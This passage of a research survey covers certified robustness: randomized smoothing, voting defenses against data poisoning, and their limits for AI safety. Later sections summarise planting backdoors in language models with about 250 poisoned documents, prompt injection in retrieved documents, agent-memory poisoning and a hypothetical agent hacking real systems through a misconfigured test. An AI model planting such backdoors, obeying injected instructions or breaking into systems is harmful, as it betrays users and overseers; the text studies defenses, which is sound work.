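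Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) project the image onto a space with far fewer dimensions, chosen to retain most of what distinguishes real images, and add the noise there. The certified region can then extend much farther in directions that the projection discards. Levine's method with a single shared splitting point also falls outside the theorem's assumptions because its noise is not independent across pixels, but its guarantee is for L1. Levine and Feizi left open whether such a method exists for other distances.

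Kumar and colleagues recommended noise that adapts to the input. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann found in 2022 that this approach is also limited by dimension, since in large images the certificate remains useful only if the noise level changes very slowly from one input to the next.

Vote shares can guarantee even less when a system discards some of the noisy copies. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, consider a classifier that ignores copies on which the network is unsure. Suppose it discards nine copies in ten and the winner takes 90% of the rest. The winner then has only 9% of all the copies, and putting 90% into the usual formula can produce a false certificate. For any winning share between one half and one, Khilji et al. construct filters for which an arbitrarily small change flips the answer. The shares among the surviving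 copies therefore guarantee no radius unless more is known about the filter.

Khilji and colleagues measured the effect of this error on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, using a released classifier that keeps only copies with a confidence above 0.9. At an L2 radius of 0.5, the faulty calculation gave 60% certified accuracy. Counting the discarded copies in the total gave a valid figure of 32%, below the 39% for smoothing without a filter. In a set of 128 images, they confirmed 12 cases where the classifier's answer changed inside the radius given by the faulty calculation.

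Knowing the shape of the filter recovers part of the loss. Khilji and colleagues certified 892 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2 with a different filter whose geometry they could analyze. The corrected vote count alone certified 725 with the same filter, and ordinary smoothing certified 948.

### How much poisoning any defense can tolerate

Adding noise works poorly against poisoning, where the input to protect is the whole training set. When Weber and colleagues tried it on 13,007 MNIST images, their largest certificate was 2 pixels across the entire set, according to Levine and Feizi. DPA avoids this by counting training examples, but with k networks, no certificate can exceed k/2, the point at which an attack reaches half the votes.

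SS-DPA often reaches that ceiling. On CIFAR-10, its median certificate is 25 flipped labels with 50 parts, exactly k/2, and 124 with 250 parts. Raising the ceiling requires more parts, which leaves each network fewer labels to learn from. With 1,000 parts the median is 392, well below the limit of 500, so the networks' accuracy has become the constraint.

Finite Aggregation, the method in the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues, can give a stronger guarantee with the same amount of data per network. It divides the training set into kd small pieces and gives each piece to d of kd networks, where d is now a chosen number of repeats. Each network still sees 1/k of the data on average, and a poisoned example still reaches 1/k of the votes. The guarantee improves because it takes into account how the affected networks voted before the attack. With k = 50 and d = 32, one poisoned example reaches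 32 of 1,600 networks. If 20 of them voted for the winner, 8 for the runner-up and 4 for other labels, the attack can reduce the lead by at most 44 votes. If their original votes were ignored, the bound would be 64.

On CIFAR-10, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy against 10 insertions or deletions from 46.44% to 50.31% with almost no change in clean accuracy, but it required training 1,600 networks instead of 50. In 2023, Rezaei and colleagues improved on both methods with Run-Off Election, which adds a second vote between the two leading labels and often needs much less computation than Finite Aggregation.

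*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defense can tolerate. If even the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to predict a given input's label reliably, the paper conjectures that no defense using a training set of N examples can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned ones on that input, up to a constant factor. The attacker knows the true data distribution, may insert and remove examples, and succeeds by reducing the chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess.

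Wang and colleagues proved this relation in three idealized settings:

- **Naming groups.** The inputs already fall into k perfectly separated classes, and only the labels are missing. Learning takes on the order of k examples, and poisoning about N/k defeats any defense.
- **Pure memorization.** There are m unrelated inputs, and the label of one says nothing about the others. Learning takes on the order of m examples, and poisoning about N/m is enough.
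- **Bell-shaped classes.** The examples of each of k classes scatter around a center. The closer the input is to being equally far from the two nearest centers, the more examples learning takes and the fewer poisoned ones are needed.

They also proved a more general result that supports the N/n rule. If two possible data distributions differ by a small amount δ, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell them apart, while an attacker can make them indistinguishable by changing an average of δN of the N training examples. It remains a conjecture that every classification task follows the N/n rule.

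One of the earlier SS-DPA results comes close to the first setting. A specialized version that distinguished only the digits 1 and 7 classified 95.5% of the test images correctly and certified all of those answers against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. A learner needs very few labels to name two classes that are easy to separate without labels, so the conjecture allows a defense to withstand an attack on a large fraction of the training set.

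If the conjecture is true, DPA is already optimal up to a constant factor, provided that its base classifiers learn from as few examples as possible. Splitting N training examples into parts of n gives N/n networks, and a large lead in their vote withstands a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. Strengthening the defense would then mean finding a learning method that needs less data.

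Wang and colleagues tested this by training DPA's networks with stronger data augmentation, which adds altered versions of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the networks matched their earlier accuracy with half the data, so DPA could divide the training set into twice as many parts. It then tolerated attacks roughly twice as large at similar certified accuracy. On a set of German traffic signs, it tolerated attacks more than three times as large.

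Conversely, a defense clearly stronger than DPA should contain a more data-efficient learner. Jia and colleagues' nearest-neighbor defense, which labels an image by the most similar training images, tolerated far more poisoning than DPA when low clean accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues used a similar rule as DPA's base classifier, DPA became about as robust as that defense. These experiments support the link between data efficiency and robustness, but they cannot establish the upper limit, which is a claim about every possible defense.

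## How far the guarantees meet the needs of AI safety

Levine presents his work on certificates as a response to a security problem. In the abstract of *Scalable Methods for Robust Machine Learning*, he calls adversarial attacks "a real security threat" and describes them as especially concerning in safety-critical applications. He also warns that accuracy on ordinary test data can overstate how well a model will perform once people rely on it. AI safety research is also concerned with several other ways a deployed system can fail.

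### Stable answers and correct answers

A certificate proves only that a label is stable, so a wrong label can have one. Suppose the column defense classifies a photograph of a truck, and 27 of its 32 columns vote "automobile" while 5 vote "truck". A 5×5 patch can reduce this 22-vote lead by at most 16 votes, so the wrong label "automobile" has a certificate that holds with certainty. This defense mislabels about 16% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images, and a user cannot tell from the certificate whether a given image is one of them.

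*Is Certifying ℓ_p Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) sets out the case against such certificates before defending them. After a decade of research, companies still deploy vulnerable models, and few use certified defenses. The usual threat model limits attackers to small changes, which real attackers can exceed, yet gives them too much power by letting them control every pixel. A classifier is also usually one component of a larger system, which may be unsafe even if the classifier is stable.

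They answer that resistance to small changes is a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. A broader requirement, such as stability under any change that leaves the meaning intact, would be better, but nobody can define it precisely enough for a proof. A second network could judge whether two images mean the same thing, but an attacker could then fool both networks at once. Work on small distances also helps with some larger changes. For example, rotating a photograph alters most of its pixels, but researchers can limit the angle of rotation instead of the change in pixels.

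The objection that real attackers make large changes is weaker against Levine's patch defense. Mangal and colleagues mention patches that made a vision system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Levine's certificate holds for any content inside the patch, but it covers only one square patch of limited size.

Certificates can also filter images while a system is running. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most ε, and the image that arrives has a certified radius larger than ε. The original image then lies within that radius, so the attack cannot have changed the label. The system can reject images without a large enough certificate or pass them to a person. An attacker can still disrupt the system by making many images fail the check.

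Mangal and colleagues consider smoothing too slow for this purpose and recommend Lipschitz networks, which several of them helped develop. Their objection applies mainly to smoothing methods that rely on sampling. Levine's column defense needs only 32 network runs for a CIFAR-10 image, though his exact L1 method needs about 3,000 at its highest noise level.

### Training data that an attacker can reach

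A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, so ordinary testing can miss it. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities studied how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added to the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents that each contained a trigger followed by gibberish.

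Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when trained on 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data.

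DPA's certificates also count examples, so the two results can be compared directly. An ensemble of k networks can tolerate at most k/2 insertions, so withstanding 250 takes at least 500 networks, even if they all agree. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or word fragments), or 20 per parameter. Dividing that text among 500 networks gives each 520 million tokens, enough at the same ratio for a model of 26 million parameters. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so all 500 networks together would require about 1/500 as much as the original. But each would be 1/23 the size of the smallest model in the study and far less capable than the original.

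Wang and Feizi measured this loss in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They used narrower networks for the smaller parts of the data, so training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, versus 5.3 hours for one full-sized network. Accuracy fell from 52.5% with the single network to 35.9% with the data in three parts and 18.3% with 16. With 16 parts, the defense can certify an answer against at most 8 poisoned images. With 500 parts, each network would train on fewer than three photographs per class on average.

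The loss was smaller on an easier task. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as correct if the right class ranked in the top 100 of the 1,000, partitioning into 16 parts lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 83.2%. Partitioning may therefore be more practical for a coarse judgment, such as whether a request is harmful, than for a general-purpose model. This fits the Lethal Dose Conjecture, which proposes that a defense can tolerate more poison when the task requires fewer examples.

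The certificate is also based on the very cautious assumption that one poisoned example is enough to take over a network. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 were too few. If someone split the largest model's training text into just three parts, each part would contain about 83 of 250 poisoned documents, which might be too few to backdoor any of the three networks. This is an extrapolation, not a guarantee, and an attacker could respond by planting three times as many documents.

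Wang and Feizi found some protection beyond the certified limit. They put a 16×16 black square and a false label on 32 training images, which is four times the certified limit for 16 parts. The attack succeeded on 70% of test images against a single network and on 23% against 16 networks. With 384 poisoned images, however, the rates were 98% and 97%.

Generated text raises a further problem for DPA, which certifies a choice from a fixed list of labels. A language model instead writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) illustrates this with a quantity that could come out as 2.2g or 2.3g. A certificate for one token is valid only if the preceding text stays the same, and poisoning may change that text too. The quantity also spans several tokens, so certifying a single one is not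 enough. The paper builds guarantees for longer outputs from an ensemble's vote on each token.

### Acting over many steps

An agent that plays a game or steers a vehicle makes a long series of decisions, and an attacker may interfere with any of its observations. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) gives the attacker a budget B, which limits the combined L2 size of all the changes made during an episode. The attacker can divide this budget unevenly among the observations. In the video game Pong, for instance, the best moment to attack is when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

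Earlier certificates protected each action separately, and a single unprotected action could make the guarantee on the final result useless. Policy smoothing instead certifies the total reward, so the guarantee can hold even if some actions change. The method adds Gaussian noise to every observation before the agent chooses an action.

The proof for images does not carry over directly, because this attacker can adapt. The agent's early actions reveal something about the noise it received, and the attacker can use that information when choosing later changes. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting does not weaken the guarantee. In the worst case, the attacker does as much damage by spending the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. The bound therefore has the same form as the one for images. If the agent reaches a certain reward with probability p when nobody attacks,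 it does so under attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

An agent that normally wins 95% of its games will thus win at least 74% against an attacker whose budget equals σ.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on a version of Pong that ends with the first goal, usually after about 100 steps, and on Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In both, the average reward guaranteed to the smoothed agent was higher than the reward an undefended agent earned under attack. The guarantees were computed by Monte Carlo sampling over 10,000 episodes and hold with 95% confidence.

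The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. Length can matter because an attacker who changes every observation by the same amount needs a larger total budget in a longer game, and the formula gives a weaker guarantee for a larger budget. Changing each observation by 0.1σ takes a budget of σ over 100 steps and 10σ over 10,000 steps, and at 10σ the guaranteed probability is practically zero. The method also takes the reward as given, so if the designer has specified the wrong reward, the certificate guarantees performance only on that reward.

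After moving to Texas, Levine worked on proving that a system learns something correctly, a kind of guarantee that involves no attacker. A robot's camera shows some things the robot can control and many it cannot. The task is to learn an encoder that extracts the controllable part of each observation, and a map of how actions change that part.

*Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) showed that an earlier method, AC-State, does not always work as its designers had claimed. AC-State trains the encoder to predict the first action on a path from the path's first and last observations. Its designers thought paths of up to D steps were enough, where D is the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Levine and colleagues constructed a four-state example with D = 3 in which AC-State merges two of the states unless it uses paths of 4 steps.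 In systems that move in regular cycles, it can fail no matter how long the paths are.

Their corrected method, ACDF, allows paths of up to 2D² + D steps, or 21 in this example. It also requires the encoder's output, together with the action taken, to predict the next state. Levine and colleagues proved that this yields a correct encoder if training succeeds perfectly on unlimited data.

*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2024) presents STEEL, an algorithm that needs only a limited amount of data and never has to return the system to its starting point. STEEL repeats a sequence of actions until the controllable part settles into a loop, so it can observe the same states repeatedly. With a probability the user chooses in advance, it learns the exact map and an encoder of the desired accuracy.

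The proof requires that actions have fixed effects on the controllable part and that every state can be reached from every other. The user must also know upper limits on the number of states and on how long the background noise stays correlated, and the right encoder must be among the candidates. STEEL succeeded in every simulation on two toy problems. In one, a maze with 68 positions, it took about 41 million steps, while earlier methods without this guarantee had needed between 1,000 and 10,000. Unlike an image certificate, the theorem establishes that an answer is right. That answer is a map of what the agent can control, and the theorem does not cover how the agent will use it.

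### Voting defenses for language models

In 2025 and 2026, several groups adapted these ideas to language models, which can be attacked through their input text. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The defense in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) is a form of randomized ablation. Each run keeps the tokens that give the prompt its structure and a random selection of the others. The probability that a run keeps none of the tokens an attacker has changed follows the same formula as for pixels.

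This makes long attacks hard to certify against. If each run keeps 20 of 100 tokens, the vote can withstand at most 3 changed tokens. To withstand 20 changes, each run could keep at most 3 tokens, and few requests make sense with 97% of their tokens missing. The guarantee also compares the attacked prompt with an original version, so an attacker who rewrites the whole request is outside the threat model.

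Other defenses protect systems that search for documents and answer from what they find. An attacker can plant false statements in a document, or plant instructions to the model (a prompt injection). *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document separately and uses a second model to detect contradictions between the answers. It then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers agree, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie, and generates the final answer from that set.

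Without the defense, a prompt injection in the highest-ranked of ten documents lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 66.6% to 31.2%. With the defense, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 59.6%.

Shen and colleagues also proved that if an attacker controls at most a fifth of the documents, the probability that the defense keeps a malicious one shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows. This requires an accurate contradiction detector. If eight of ten documents are honest, the detector must wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than about 6% of comparisons between honest answers. The detector they used has an overall error rate of about 9% on a standard benchmark and 30% on a deliberately difficult one. These are not exactly the error rate in the theorem, but they are reason to doubt that its conditions hold for ten documents. At that scale, the defense's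 measured accuracy is better evidence that it works than the theorem is.

Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that voting on answers works only if single documents contain the whole answer and the search finds enough good ones. Running a large model once per document may also cost too much. Their alternative, modeled partly on DPA, divides each document into fragments and protects the search. It then selects the documents that appear most often across many searches, which loses DPA's guarantee. Selecting only one document would restore the guarantee, but the system would often miss useful information.

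AI agents that work on long tasks may also store memories, which an attacker can poison. *SMSR* (2026) describes a defense that first discards memories without a valid cryptographic signature. To handle attackers who can sign their entries, it then runs the model several times, each time on a random selection of the remaining memories. A judge classifies each response as correct, malicious or neither, and the defense uses the majority verdict. If each run uses three of ten memories and two of the ten are poisoned, 53% of the runs will include at least one poisoned memory. The majority verdict may still be correct, but counting the unaffected runs no longer proves that it will be.

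All these defenses assume that an attacker controls only a limited part of the input, but harm can also occur without an attacker. Suppose a company tests an AI agent's hacking skills and tells the agent that its environment is a simulation, but a configuration error has connected that environment to the internet. If the agent breaks into real systems, it does harm even though nobody tampered with its input. A robustness certificate doesn't cover this case, because it compares an attacked input with a clean one, and here the clean input itself leads to the harm.

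### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs that cover this kind of harm too. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose combining a mathematical model of how an AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm, and the model may include uncertainty about how the world works.

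Levine's certificates are a small example of this scheme. The threat model describes what can happen, the specification is that the label must not change, and counting the votes verifies that it won't. The proof is manageable because the threat model and the specification are so simple.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification can extend to the threats that matter most. He argues that a proof applies to symbols, and guarantees something about the physical world only if the model behind it is accurate and the starting conditions are known. For something as complicated as the human body, researchers have neither a sufficiently complete model nor the necessary measurements.

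The verifier can also be faulty. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports three weaknesses in a published program that computes certificates for Lipschitz networks. Two were programming errors, and the third came from rounding. One of the programming errors let an attacker who chose a network's initial weights obtain certificates for inputs that were not robust. The paper's remedy is a certifier whose code is proved free of all three weaknesses.

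AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer can check, so the work of proving is becoming less of an obstacle. Dickson's objection concerns the world model, and more proofs do not make that model more accurate. In the example of the misconfigured test, the company believes the environment is isolated. If it put that belief into a world model, a verifier could correctly prove, within that model, that no outside system was at risk.
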